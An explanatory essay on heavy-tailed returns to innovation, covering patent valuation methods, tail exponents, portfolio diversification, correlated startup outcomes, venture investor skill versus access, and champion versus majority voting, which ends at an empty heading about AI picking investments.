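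Arora and colleagues still consider the original method sound for studying whether valuable patents go on to have other features, such as more citations, provided that researchers correct the margins of error. Other economists have tried to repair the method. According to Arora and colleagues, Federle, Harhoff and Kreyer (2025) give more of a week's total to patents with publicly known signs of quality, rather than dividing it equally among a company's new patents. *Valuation of Patents using Stock Market Responses* (Wang, 2023) instead develops two separate measures from abnormal returns on patent owners' shares.

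The choice of grant day is also questionable. Dang, Motohashi and Zhao (2025) found that drug companies' shares react almost as strongly when the patent office publishes an application as when it grants the patent. Investors may already have priced in much of what they know about a promising drug by grant day. Kogan and colleagues found only weak reactions to publication across all industries, so the problem may be worst in pharmaceuticals.

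### Citations

Patents cite earlier patents on related technology. Economists often use the number of citations a patent receives as a measure of its importance, because the counts are freely available for every patent. Citations have a far lighter tail than financial returns. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated tail exponents of 3 to 5 for citations to European and American patents, and around 0.7 for financial returns, using Harvard's licence income and owners' valuations of Dutch and British patents.

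With an exponent of 4, one in 10,000 patents in the tail has more than ten times the minimum number of citations. The top 10% of patents in the tail would hold 16% of the tail's citations at an exponent of 5 and 22% at an exponent of 3. With an exponent of 0.7 for patent value, one in five patents in the tail is worth more than ten times the minimum, and a single patent can account for most of the total value.

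Citation counts understate how unequal patents are in economic value, partly because every citation counts the same, whether it comes from a worthless patent or from the one behind a best-selling drug. The number of later patents on related technology also limits how many citations a patent can get in practice, while the limit on sales is much higher. Two equally influential inventions can earn very different sums if one serves a market a thousand times larger, or if only one owner has the factories and sales staff to exploit it.

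Highly cited patents are also not always the most valuable. In 2001 IBM received a patent on a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane toilet. Later patents cited it 21 times, which put it in the top 20% for its year, but IBM let it lapse by not paying the renewal fees. Kogan and colleagues also describe a study of licensing revenue by Abrams, Akcigit and Popadak, in which the relation between citations and value was an upside-down U. Abrams and colleagues attribute this to defensive patenting. Kogan and colleagues found no such reversal in their own data and suspect that the results differ because the samples do.

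Even where citations and value rise together, the link is weak. In Kogan and colleagues' simplest comparison, which adjusts for year and field of technology, patents with ten times as many citations were worth only about 50% more. Among patents that the same company received in the same year, the difference was about 1%. The stock-market method causes some of this weakness, because it assigns the same value to every patent a company receives on one day. But if patent value depended on citations this weakly and on nothing else, it would be more evenly distributed than citations are. The heavy tail in value must therefore come largely from things that citations don't measure.

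### Private value and value to society

Fees, surveys, royalties and share prices all measure a patent's private value, which is its worth to its owner. An invention's value to society also includes benefits to customers and later inventors, minus losses to others. A patent on a minor technical advance can be very profitable if it keeps competitors out of a market.

Kogan and colleagues found signs of both effects. When the estimated value of a company's new patents was one standard deviation higher, the company grew 2.5% to 4.6% more over the next five years. When its competitors' patents were worth one standard deviation more, it grew 2.7% to 5.1% less. Some of an owner's gain therefore probably comes at the expense of rivals. But the gains don't appear to be merely a transfer, because output in the whole economy was also higher after years with more valuable patents. A rise of one standard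 deviation in patent value was followed by 1.6% to 6.5% higher output over five years.

Arora and colleagues regard citations as a better guide to an invention's value to society than to the private value of its patent. They found that patents based on science received more citations than other patents with the same estimated private value, which suggests that more of their benefit went to later inventors. If citations measured social value exactly, social value would be far less concentrated than owners' profits. But a citation to an invention that saves a few minutes counts as much as a citation to one that saves lives, so the citation tail exponents of 3 to 5 are weak evidence that inventions' benefits to society are spread more evenly than their owners' profits.

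## Does spreading bets still work when the tail is this heavy?

Investors usually manage risk by spreading their money across many bets. If the bets are independent, the average return becomes more predictable as their number grows, at a rate that depends on the tail. Under a lognormal distribution, the average always converges eventually, but a power law with a tail exponent of 1 or less has no finite mean for it to converge to. Economists have disagreed since the 1990s about which of the two describes the returns to innovation.

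### Lognormal or power law?

Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the tail of patented invention value distributions*, fitted three curves to owners' valuations of full-term German patents. A lognormal with two adjustable parameters fitted better than both a power law with one and the more flexible Singh-Maddala distribution, which has three. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, had already found that university royalties, drug profits and startup returns were closer to a lognormal than to a power law.

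Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the values look lognormal overall but argue that the tails are fatter than a lognormal's. In the published version of their study, the tail exponents for financial returns range from about 0.6 to 1. Part of the disagreement is about where the tail begins. A low cut-off includes many ordinary patents, which outnumber the outliers and dominate the fit, but a high one leaves very few patents to fit.

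Random percentage changes produce a lognormal because they multiply together. Suppose a company starts at a value V₀ and each month its value is multiplied by a random factor m. After T months it is worth

V = V₀ · m₁ · m₂ · … · m_T.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln V = ln V₀ + ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m_T.

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random terms approximately follows a bell curve, so V is approximately lognormal. Economists call this Gibrat's law, after Robert Gibrat, who described it in 1931.

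Scherer and colleagues tested the idea on venture-backed technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. The companies' share prices moved almost at random, with an average monthly standard deviation of 18.6%. The researchers then simulated 100 companies that each started at $1,000 and grew by an average of 1.03% a month, with random swings of the same size. Every simulated company had the same prospects, so any differences between them came from luck. After ten years the best was worth $76,848 and the middle one about $460. The top ten held 67% of the total value, compared with 62% for the top tenth of the real companies.

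The simulation was designed to produce lognormal values, but the top 25 looked like a power law. A straight line through them on a logarithmic chart gave a tail exponent of 2.29 after two years, 1.23 after four and 1.00 after ten. An analyst who saw only the top 25 values after ten years might conclude that the mean was infinite, although the simulation's rules imply a mean of about $3,400.

A large enough sample would distinguish a lognormal from a power law, because a lognormal's apparent exponent rises further out in the tail, while a power law's stays the same. After ten years, the logarithms of the simulated values have a standard deviation of about 2. For a lognormal with that spread, Newman's recommended formula would give an exponent of about 0.8 for the top quarter of values, 1.1 for the top tenth and 1.5 for the top 1%. Telling 1.5 from 1.1 with reasonable confidence would take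 around 50 results in the top 1%, and therefore about 5,000 attempts. The German survey covered only 772 patents, and the larger of Scherer and colleagues' two venture samples covered only 670 startups.

Othman had more data, with 1,808 early-stage investments made through AngelList, an online investment platform. The fitted lognormal underestimates returns above about 10x. Othman rejected it because the best investment returned more than 100x, which would be virtually impossible under that curve. But only 1% of the profitable investments returned 22x or more, so the rejection is based on at most 18 investments.

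Those returns also included paper gains, generally valued at the price of the company's latest funding round. The investments also differed in age, and under random growth, the returns on older investments have had more time to spread out. A mixture of lognormals with different spreads has a fatter tail than a single lognormal. Othman's result is therefore good evidence against one lognormal for all the investments, but weaker evidence for a power law.

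### The exponents on one scale

Published estimates are easier to compare as tail exponents. Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*, use a density exponent of 2.05, which is equivalent to a tail exponent of 1.05. They chose this value to match several published data sets and the records of Moonfire, the venture firm where they work. Companies rarely record what their research earns, so Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, used cinema revenues to estimate an exponent for the returns to research. They reasoned that films, like research, depend on talent, investment and luck.

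| Data | Published exponent | Tail exponent *a* | Results in the fitted tail | Mean, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AngelList investments (Othman) | 2.3, density | 1.3 | – | 4.3 |
| Venture returns, chosen for simulation (Farina and colleagues) | 2.05, density | 1.05 | – | 21 |
| 383 startups, Venture Economics (Scherer and colleagues) | 0.97, tail | 0.97 | 136 | infinite |
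| 670 startups, Horsley Keogh (Scherer and colleagues) | 0.90, tail | 0.90 | 285 | infinite |
| Patent values and licence income (Silverberg and Verspagen) | 0.6–1, tail | 0.6–1 | – | infinite |
| Top 100 films of 1993 (Sornette and Zajdenweber) | 1.3, tail | 1.3 | 100 | 4.3 |

When the exponent *a* is near 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the mean. Reducing *a* from 1.3 to 1.05 raises the mean from 4.3 to 21 times the minimum. Sornette and Zajdenweber put the error at about 25% for an exponent fitted to 20 results, so if such a sample gives an estimate of 1.3, the true value could easily be 1.

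Scherer and colleagues' two venture exponents are probably too low. They aimed to fit the most valuable quarter of each sample, but where the data came grouped into ranges, they had to extend the tail to the edge of a range. As a result, they fitted 36% of the Venture Economics startups and 43% of the Horsley Keogh ones. If the true distribution bends downwards on a log-log plot, as a lognormal does, including that much of the sample lowers the exponent. The mean return on venture investments is therefore probably finite, though the true exponent may be only just above 1. This is less certain for patents, where several estimates are well below 1.

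### How slowly averages settle

When *a* is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the largest results make the average erratic. Suppose a fund makes n equal bets. Each has a probability x^(−*a*) of returning more than x, so we expect about one to exceed the level at which n · x^(−*a*) = 1. That level is n^(1/*a*). Because each bet holds only 1/n of the money, the biggest winner adds roughly n^(1/*a*)/n to the fund's average return. Its size is largely a matter of luck, and the typical error in the average shrinks at the same rate:

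typical error ∝ n^(1/*a* − 1).

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(*a*/(*a* − 1)) times as many bets, or about 20 times as many at *a* = 1.3. If the variance is finite, the error shrinks with the square root of n, so four times as many bets are enough.

| Tail exponent *a* | Increase in bets needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| above 2 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 1.43 | 10 times |
| 1.3 | 20 times |
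| 1.17 | about 120 times |
| 1.05 | about 2 million times |

The rows for 1.43 and 1.17 are one standard error above and below an exponent of 1.3 estimated from 100 winning investments. An investor with that much data could not tell whether halving the error would take ten times as many bets or more than a hundred times as many. At Farina and colleagues' exponent of 1.05, no fund could make enough bets to halve it.

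Reaction Wheel's blog post *Power Laws in Venture Portfolio Construction* (2017) criticises simulations that hide this problem by putting every large success into one category, such as 10x. In one such simulation, the average return stays close to 1.9x even for small portfolios, and adding investments steadily reduces the risk. When *a* is greater than 1, the law of large numbers still makes averages settle, but too slowly to help most funds. The post's conclusion that the law does not work with fat tails is therefore too strong in that case.

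Whether returns follow a power law or a lognormal makes little practical difference to a fund with a few dozen companies, because its average return would be very uncertain under either, but it matters to someone who could make thousands of bets. If the logarithms of lognormal returns have a standard deviation of 2, as in the ten-year simulation, the standard deviation of the returns themselves is about seven times their mean. Cochrane's estimate of venture volatility implies nearly the same spread after only five years. The average of 100 such bets would have a standard error of 73% of the mean, and reducing this to 10% would take about 5,400 bets.

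If *a* is below 1, the average never settles. At *a* = 0.9, the largest of 100 results is typically around 170 times the minimum, which adds 1.7 times the minimum to the average. The largest of 10,000 results is around 28,000 times the minimum and adds 2.8 times the minimum. As more results come in, they are likely to include a new winner big enough to raise the average again.

Sornette and Zajdenweber estimate that at *a* = 2/3, the largest discovery typically accounts for about a fifth of all the wealth from research, however long the record. The true share is probably higher. When *a* is below 1 and the record is long, the total averages 1/(1 − *a*) times the largest result. At *a* = 2/3, that is three times, so the largest discovery would hold a third or more of the wealth on average. At *a* = 0.9, it would hold a tenth or more, even among a million bets.

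Real payoffs have a ceiling, since no company can be worth more than the whole economy. A ceiling makes the mean finite, but it helps only portfolios large enough to reach it. Suppose that *a* is 0.9 and no bet can return more than 10,000 times the minimum. Only about one bet in 4,000 would reach the ceiling, so the average of a 100-bet fund would nearly always behave as if there were no ceiling. The mean would be about 16 times the minimum, or about 23 times if the ceiling were ten times higher, and the fund could hardly tell from its own results which ceiling was right.

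The same problem affects governments that judge research by its results. Sornette and Zajdenweber simulated a country that spends 1% of its income on research each year and earns returns with a tail exponent of 1.3. In one version, research adds about 1% a year to the economy on average, after its cost. But by their formula, it earns back less than it costs in 59% of years, and most of the growth comes from a few lucky discoveries. They conclude that assessments covering only a few decades are unreliable, and that mainly countries and major companies can withstand such swings. They took the exponent from films, so the simulation shows the effect of a heavy tail, not the returns research earns in practice.

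Scherer and Harhoff give governments similar advice based on the innovation data. They recommend supporting a sizeable number of projects and judging a programme by its few big successes rather than by how many projects fail. They also warn that substantial variability remains even with a large number of projects.

### Why it still pays to spread

An unpredictable average isn't a reason to put everything into one bet. A single bet returns more than x with probability x^(−*a*). If a fund divides the same money equally among n independent bets, one bet can lift the whole fund above x by returning more than n · x. For very large x, the chance that one of them does so is about

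n · (n · x)^(−*a*) = n^(1−*a*) · x^(−*a*).

Spreading money over n bets therefore multiplies the chance of an enormous return by n^(1−*a*). With 100 bets and *a* = 1.3, the factor is 0.25, so the fund is a quarter as likely as a single bet to return an enormous multiple, but it is also much less likely to end up with almost nothing. With *a* = 0.9, the factor is about 1.6, so spreading makes an enormous return more likely, because the extra chances of finding an outlier outweigh the smaller stake in it.

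*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proved more generally that when the tail exponent is 1 or less, a portfolio of independent bets is more likely than a single bet to exceed any given return above the minimum. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended this result, showing that whenever one portfolio is more evenly spread than another, it has the better chance of exceeding any such return. Cautious investors and gamblers alike therefore do best by putting the same amount into every available bet.

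The same mathematics leads to the opposite conclusion for insurers. If catastrophe losses have a tail exponent of 1 or less, pooling them makes each insurer more likely to suffer a loss above any given size. Each insurer pays only a share of any one loss, but it has to pay more often.

The result also covers bets that usually pay nothing and only occasionally draw from a power law, which fairly describes many research projects. A version for capped payoffs can't hold for every return up to the cap, because a fund reaches the maximum only if all its bets do, while a single bet needs only its own success. More generally, if the mean is finite, spreading money across equally good bets doesn't change the average return, so it can't improve the odds of reaching every level of return at once.

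Farina and colleagues simulated funds with between 1 and 300 companies, assuming a tail exponent of 1.05 and running 100,000 funds of each size on each of 20 sets of returns. Larger funds were less likely to lose money, and above 200 companies the chance of a loss was close to zero. No fund with 100 companies returned less than 0.55x. The chance of doubling the fund's money rose steeply with the number of companies, but the chance of making 5x or 10x hardly changed.

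Capping the return on each investment weakened the case for large portfolios. With a cap of 50x, the chance of doubling the fund's money peaked at about 40 companies and then fell. With a cap of 100x, it levelled off at about 100 companies. Higher caps restored the advantage of larger funds. Uneven stakes also lowered the worst return, as Chen and colleagues' theorem would suggest. When the largest investment could be up to ten times the smallest, the worst return fell from 0.094x to 0.077x among funds of ten companies, and from 0.565x to 0.532x among funds of 100.

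Spreading bets can't make them profitable if they lose money on average. Farina and colleagues also tried a tail exponent of 1.5, at which their formulas imply a mean return of about 0.85x. Adding companies then made a loss more certain, and they found that the smallest portfolios did best. They report a similar pattern at 1.3, which is hard to explain because their formulas imply a mean of about 1.3x at that exponent, so a large enough portfolio should make a loss unlikely.

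### Ten companies against the whole market

Peter Thiel advises investors to hold only "seven or eight promising companies" that they think could each return 10x. Most early-stage funds hold more, so Othman tested portfolios of ten. The simulation picked ten investments at random from the 1,808 on AngelList, repeated this 50,000 times, and compared the results with putting the same amount into all 1,808.

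Before fees, the whole market did better than 66% of the random portfolios. The most common result for a portfolio of ten was a small profit, well below the market's return, because most portfolios contained none of the biggest winners. A few did very well, and the best typically returned about 19x.

After fees, the market beat 74% of portfolios, a larger share than before fees. Othman assumed that fund managers charge 10% of the capital over the life of the fund and keep 20% of its overall profit, while AngelList keeps 20% of the gain on each profitable investment. The figure was similar for other portfolio sizes, except that portfolios of more than 100 companies consistently did worse than the market because of their management fees.

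To check that a few unusual companies weren't responsible for the result, Othman reran the experiment on artificial returns, drawing the losers' returns from the real data and the winners' from the fitted power law. In the median of five runs, the market beat 73% of portfolios before fees and 78% after, so the heavy tail alone was enough to produce the result.

Before fees, a randomly chosen small portfolio has the same expected return as the market. It falls short of the market about two thirds of the time because the remaining third includes portfolios with very large gains, which raise the average. Spreading bets gives an investor a better chance of earning close to the average, which matters a great deal to someone who can invest in only one fund. An institution that backs hundreds of small funds already has most of that protection.

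The simulation picks companies at random, whereas Thiel's advice depends on investors being able to recognise promising ones. If they can't, a small portfolio will usually miss the outliers. In Kerr and colleagues' data, 6% of startups produced half of the gross return. A random set of eight would include none of those startups about 61% of the time, compared with 8% for a set of 40 and 0.2% for a set of 100.

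AngelList also has an interest in the answer, since it earns fees from investors who spread their money across its deals. An investor can't in practice buy the whole early-stage market, and Othman's "market" contains only companies that raised money through AngelList and had already exited or changed in value.

### When bets succeed or fail together

All these calculations treat the bets as independent. But startups in the same industry share customers, technology and investors, so a change in the market can help or hurt many of them at once. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model that banks use to estimate how many loans will default together. Each startup gets a hidden score, partly its own and partly shared with similar startups. A startup becomes an outlier if its score passes a threshold, which is set to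 match its intended chance of success.

In a modeled portfolio of 40 deals, each with a 4% chance of becoming an outlier, the expected number of outliers is 1.6 whether or not the deals are correlated. But the portfolio had no outliers 19.6% of the time when the deals were independent, compared with 32.4% when they were correlated deals in the same sector. Dividing the deals equally among five sectors reduced this to 29.2%. When the model also included shared risks from location and from whether the founders had started a company before, the figure for the five-sector portfolio rose to 32.5%.

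The 40 correlated deals had the same 32.4% chance of producing no outlier as about 28 independent deals would. Correlation also reduced the benefit of better deals. Raising each deal's chance of success from 4% to 8% cut the risk of no outlier from 19.6% to 3.7% when the deals were independent, but only from 33.4% to 14.0% in the full model with correlation.

The size of these effects depends on several assumptions:

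- The average correlation between companies' hidden scores is 0.12, a value borrowed from research on bank loans.
- Sector accounts for 60% of the weight on shared risks, location for 30% and founder type for 10%.
- The correlations between groups come from the prices of listed shares between January 2020 and December 2025, which include the pandemic.
- The shared factors follow a bell curve, which Sakamoto and colleagues say may understate how often extreme successes occur together.

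In *Beyond Picking Winners*, a follow-up study from April 2026, Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues tried to replace the borrowed correlation with an estimate from venture data. They used 9,255 deals to measure how often pairs with particular characteristics both succeeded, then simulated portfolios of 40 deals. In a portfolio spread across markets, the expected number of successes was 4.4 with or without correlation. But correlation raised the chance of having no successes from 0.9% to 6.5%, and the chance of having ten or more from 1% to 10%.

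About 9% of the deals in the sample succeeded, compared with roughly 2% of all venture deals, because the data cover only deals with known outcomes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the effect would go in the same direction at lower success rates.

A more serious problem is that the data do not show the estimated correlation. Deals with repeat founders succeeded 32.5% of the time. If success were independent, both deals in a pair would succeed 32.5% × 32.5% = 10.5% of the time, which is exactly what the full data show. But the model uses made-up success probabilities that average only 17.3% for these deals. With those probabilities, both deals in an independent pair would succeed about 3% of the time, so the model treats the joint successes above 3% as evidence of correlation. Comparing every deal with every other deal in one pooled sample will nearly always give the result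 expected under independence. To detect shared shocks, researchers would need to compare deals from different years and see whether good and bad results cluster.

Both studies are therefore better at showing what correlation would do than at measuring how strong it is. Some correlation is very likely because startups depend on the same funding conditions, and attempts by copies of one AI model could be even more alike.

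Neither study accounts for how much each outlier is worth. At a tail exponent of 1.3, half of the companies valued above $1 billion would be worth less than $1.7 billion, while one in 20 would be worth more than $10 billion. A fund that has backed one outlier may therefore still have missed most of the value.

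## Can investors pick the outliers in advance?

An investor who picks startups at random needs 38 of them for a 90% chance of holding at least one of the 6% that become outliers. An investor whose picks become outliers twice as often needs 19, and one whose picks do so four times as often needs nine. An investor with perfect foresight would need only one, and the case for a large portfolio would disappear.

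An investor can beat random picking through skill at judging startups, access to startups that others cannot invest in, or luck. A track record mixes all three, so researchers have tried to separate them.

### What partners' scores predict

Kerr and colleagues studied a large, successful venture capital firm whose partners scored each startup when the firm first invested. The correlation between the average score and the logarithm of the eventual return multiple was only 0.1. Startups that returned more than 3x had received much the same scores as those that lost money. Among angel investors, the correlation between initial interest in a deal and its later success was below 0.1.

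A correlation of 0.1 is of little practical use. If scores and log returns both follow bell curves and 6% of startups become outliers, choosing only the top-scoring tenth of startups would raise the share of outliers to about 8%. With a correlation of 0.5, the share would rise to about 22%.

Good investors also turn down companies that become outliers. A friend who was renting out garage space to the two Google founders suggested that David Cowan of Bessemer meet them. Cowan reportedly asked how to leave the house without going near the garage. Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures passed on Airbnb in 2009 because the firm could not imagine air mattresses on living-room floors as the next hotel room.

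But the partners' scores cover only the startups that the firm funded, which makes foresight look worse than it is. If a firm funds the startups it likes best, their scores will all be high and close together, so the scores can't explain much of the difference in results. Similarly, height matters a great deal for becoming a professional basketball player, but it is a much weaker predictor of who is best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

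Suppose a firm funds the best-scored 1.3% of the startups it sees, and its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with log returns across all of them. Among the funded startups alone, the correlation would shrink to about 0.1, the figure Kerr and colleagues found. Their result is therefore consistent with moderate skill as well as with almost none. To tell the two apart, we need to know what happened to the startups the firm turned down.

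### A firm that recorded its rejections

*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses such records from a small venture firm in Chicago. Between 2015 and 2021 the firm considered 8,815 deals, mostly very young companies in the American Midwest. It analysed 366 of them in depth, scoring each on its team, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding, and it invested in 114, or 1.3% of those it considered. Jang and Kaplan then looked up how much venture money each company had raised by March 2024. The table leaves out companies that the firm rejected because of their location.

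| Outcome by March 2024 | Not scored (5,041) | Scored but rejected (244) | Funded (114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Raised at least $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Failed | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The firm appears to have chosen well both in deciding which companies to study and in deciding which of those to fund. Its money probably doesn't explain why the funded companies did better than the rejected ones. The first cheque averaged about $110,000, the firm gave little operational help, and most of the companies it scored and rejected raised at least $1 million from other investors. Only about nine of the scored companies raised $50 million, so the gap between funded and rejected companies at that level could be due to chance.

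An investor who selects this well needs fewer bets, but still many. An investor picking at random from the unscored companies would need 76 for a 90% chance of including one that raised $25 million, compared with 17 at the firm's success rate. Even so, two thirds of the companies the firm funded had not raised $10 million, and it had funded about 36 of the roughly 430 companies in the table that had. The firm rejected many of the others because of their industry, stage or price, so it did not misjudge all of them. Those it considered too expensive were especially likely to raise large sums later.

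Money raised is also an imperfect measure of returns. By the end of 2022, the firm's investments in companies that had raised at least $10 million had a median multiple of 3.0x, compared with 1.0x for the rest. Yet its best investment by far returned almost 70x. That company raised less than $1 million before it was acquired, so it appears in the table among the companies that never raised much. If the firm had put the same amount into every company, that one deal would have supplied about a quarter of its gross return.

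High team scores predicted that a company would raise $1 million but not that it would raise $10 million. High product scores predicted raising $10 million and $25 million, and there was some sign that high market scores predicted raising $50 million. Because the firm had relied heavily on team scores when choosing investments, Jang and Kaplan conclude that it gave them too much weight. Companies with high scores for both product and market did slightly better at raising large sums than those the firm funded. But Jang and Kaplan found this combination by trying several on the same data, so it might not work as well on new companies.

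### How much of a track record is luck?

If some investors have much better foresight than others, they should earn more over their careers. In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) used archived company websites and commercial databases to follow 16,425 American venture capitalists credited with at least one investment. They counted an investment as a success if the company went public, sold for at least five times the capital it had raised, or reached a valuation of $1 billion. Only 38% of the investors had at least one success.

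Profits were far more concentrated. Jackson and Strebulaev could estimate them for 12,151 investors, whose net profits totaled about $1.2 trillion in 2024 dollars. The top 1%, about 120 people, made 57% of that total, and the top 5% made 90%.

Heavy tails would produce much of this concentration by luck, so these shares are weaker evidence of skill than they look. In a simple model, all investors are equally good and each makes eight deals, about the average in the data, all of the same size. Half of the deals return nothing, and returns on the rest follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.3. Investors as a group get back $14 for every $6 they put in, as the average investment in the study did. The luckiest 1% would then make about 45% of all net profits, and the luckiest 5% roughly two thirds. The real shares are higher, but real investors also differ in how many deals they make and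 how much they invest, which would concentrate profits further even without differences in skill.

Repeated success is better evidence of skill. Investors with at least five earlier successes were 6.7 percentage points more likely to succeed with their next investment than investors with none. That is a substantial advantage, since the average success rate was about 14%, but it is tiny compared with the gap in profits. Investors' education and work history also predicted how many successes a fund would have, but not its returns after fees, either because successful investors keep the gains by charging more or because the data on fund returns are too poor to show the link.

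### How early success brings better deals

Success can persist for reasons other than skill. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) examined whether venture firms that did well on their first ten investments kept doing well. The study covered 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE Business School (2019), where Samila teaches. One additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate 1.6 percentage points higher among its later ones. About 20% of all investments reached an IPO, so the increase was about 8% of the average rate.

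Roughly half of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared firms that invested in the same year, state, industry and stage, so much of the early success came from where and when firms invested. The researchers then predicted each firm's early success solely from how other firms' investments had done in the same places, industries and years. This prediction doesn't reflect the firm's own skill at choosing companies, yet it forecast later success as strongly as the firm's actual early success did. Firms with early successes were also no better than other firms at picking promising new industries or regions to move into.

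An early success changed the kind of deal a firm could get. Successful firms invested in later rounds, when it is easier to see which companies are doing well, and alongside more co-investors, who brought them further deals. Accounting for these changes removed most of the remaining advantage. Nanda and colleagues conclude that founders and other investors take early success as a sign of quality, even when it came from luck, and offer the firm better deals. The advantage then sustains itself for a decade or more, although it fades as firms make more investments.

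Founders of promising startups can choose their investors, and Nanda and colleagues cite evidence that these founders accept lower valuations from prestigious firms. Nanda and colleagues also quote Dixon of Andreessen Horowitz, who said success in venture capital is perhaps 10% picking and 90% finding the right deals and persuading founders to accept the firm as a partner. One limitation of their study is that it counts every IPO equally, so a firm that was unusually good at finding companies like Google would look no better than one that backed the same number of modest IPOs.

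Jackson and Strebulaev tested the value of reputation more directly with the Midas List, a ranking of 100 leading venture capitalists published by *Forbes* almost every year since 2001. Making the list brings publicity but shouldn't make anyone a better judge of startups. They reconstructed the ranking from investors' past deals to find people who were unexpectedly included or left out, and compared the two groups' new investments in the years before and after the list came out.

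Investors who unexpectedly made the list became 5.5 percentage points more likely to invest in a company that later succeeded, an increase of about 10%. Their existing investments did no better than before. If fame had mainly helped investors attract customers, staff and money for their companies, the companies they already backed should have benefited too. Jackson and Strebulaev therefore think fame mainly improves access to new deals.

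They also compared people who just made the list with people they estimated had just missed it. The five on either side of the cut-off hardly differed in how likely they were to back a successful company, but those on the list were 14.3 percentage points more likely to back a company that later reached a valuation of $5 billion. The near misses are hard to identify, because only about 31% of the people who actually ranked 91st to 100th made the top 100 in the reconstruction. *Forbes* also collects information from the investors themselves, so it may know of promising deals that the reconstruction missed. This is less of a worry because the two groups had similar trends before the list came out, but the test is still better evidence that access matters than of how much it matters.

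Access is valuable to a venture firm, but it does not help decide how to divide money among projects that are all available. A company that runs its own AI agents can fund any of their projects, so reputation would give it no advantage. It would have to rely on judgement, and the Chicago firm's record is a better guide to that than the fortunes of famous investors.

### One enthusiast or a majority?

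Partners in a venture firm often disagree about a startup, and how the firm settles the disagreement affects which outliers it catches. In *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American venture firms about how they vote, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% let a single partner, or champion, go ahead whatever the others thought. Another 30% did so unless someone used a veto. Only 20% relied on a champion at the next stage, and even fewer did for mature startups, where most firms wanted a majority or unanimous vote. *Catching outliers*, a later version of the paper, reports that the firms say they use the champion rule to catch outliers.

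The usual argument for majority voting is that individual errors cancel out. Malenko and colleagues' model shows why this can fail when values have a heavy tail. A startup's value V is the sum of M independent characteristics, such as its technology, its market and its managers:

V = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M.

Each partner sees only the one characteristic they are an expert on. Characteristics are worth zero on average, so a startup nobody knows anything about isn't worth its cost. The partners vote at the same time, and the firm invests if at least k of them vote yes. k is 1 under the champion rule and equals the number of partners under unanimity.

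A sensible partner considers when their vote would change the outcome. Under the champion rule, it does so only if every other partner votes no, which means they saw nothing impressive. The partner should therefore vote yes only for a characteristic good enough to justify the investment anyway. Under unanimity, a vote matters only if everyone else votes yes, so a modestly good characteristic is enough for a yes, but every partner must see one.

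Whether a startup with one extraordinary strength is more valuable than one with two great strengths depends on how those strengths are distributed. If a startup has five independent characteristics that each follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.3, the chance that at least one exceeds 100 is about 1.3%, while the chance that two exceed 50 is about 0.04%. An enormous total is therefore far more likely to come from one extraordinary strength than from two great ones. If the characteristics followed a bell curve instead, two that are each three standard deviations above average would be thousands of times as likely as one that is six above.

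With heavy tails, the typical outlier is superb in one respect and ordinary in the others. If one of five partners sees something extraordinary and the other four see nothing special, a majority vote rejects the startup. Averaging the partners' scores has the same effect. This may be another reason why average scores predicted returns so poorly at the firm that Kerr and colleagues studied.

Malenko and colleagues measure the difference in a simulated firm with five partners. Each startup has 20 characteristics with a tail exponent of 1.7, and half of all startups fail regardless of their quality. A fund that makes 25 investments has a 55.7% chance of at least one 10x return under the champion rule, compared with 20.2% under majority voting and 15% under unanimity. The researchers say the gap would be smaller if the partners' opinions overlapped, as they do in practice. Even the champion rule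 misses most of the very best startups in this example, because five partners can judge only five of the 20 characteristics and nobody champions a startup whose great strength lies in one of the other 15.

The model also explains why firms change the rule in later rounds. In 8,603 financing rounds from the records of Correlation Ventures, at least three quarters of seed investments returned nothing, while the top 1% returned 125x or more. From the third major round onwards, the median investment returned 0.3x and the top 1% returned 20x or more. Because the largest returns are less extreme in later rounds, avoiding mediocre companies becomes more important relative to catching a rare outlier. Rhodes-Kropf, one of the researchers, advises Correlation Ventures and invests in it.

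The champion rule works only if partners want what is best for the firm. If they get credit for their own projects or overrate their own expertise, they will champion too many weak ones, and a majority vote becomes safer. Malenko and colleagues suggest this is one reason large companies seem not to use champions when choosing research projects.

Real decisions give the model some support. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, had access to every score given at a large American accelerator, a programme that gives young startups money and training. The accelerator ranked the finalists by their average score. If it had ranked them by their highest single score instead, it would have rejected 48 startups that it accepted and accepted 63 that it rejected. The 48 startups favoured by the average score were less likely to go out of business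 and raised more rounds of funding than the 63 favoured by the highest score, but there was some evidence that the 63 included more of the very big successes.

The model predicts this trade-off, though the samples are small for studying rare events. The comparison also favours consensus, since the accelerator gave money and training only to the consensus picks. That help may explain some of their better survival, and the big successes among the rejected startups are more striking because they happened without it.

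The same records show that champions should not work alone. When judges scored written applications by themselves, they gave 8–11% higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling. The bias disappeared once the judges interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring. The startups the accelerator chose using these later scores also did better than those it would have chosen using the solo scores, although here too the accelerator helped only the startups it chose. Fitzgerald and Ray attribute the improvement to questions that focused more on the business and less on the founders' backgrounds. To apply both lessons, a firm can have its partners examine a startup together and then let one of them approve it.

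### Could AI pick better?

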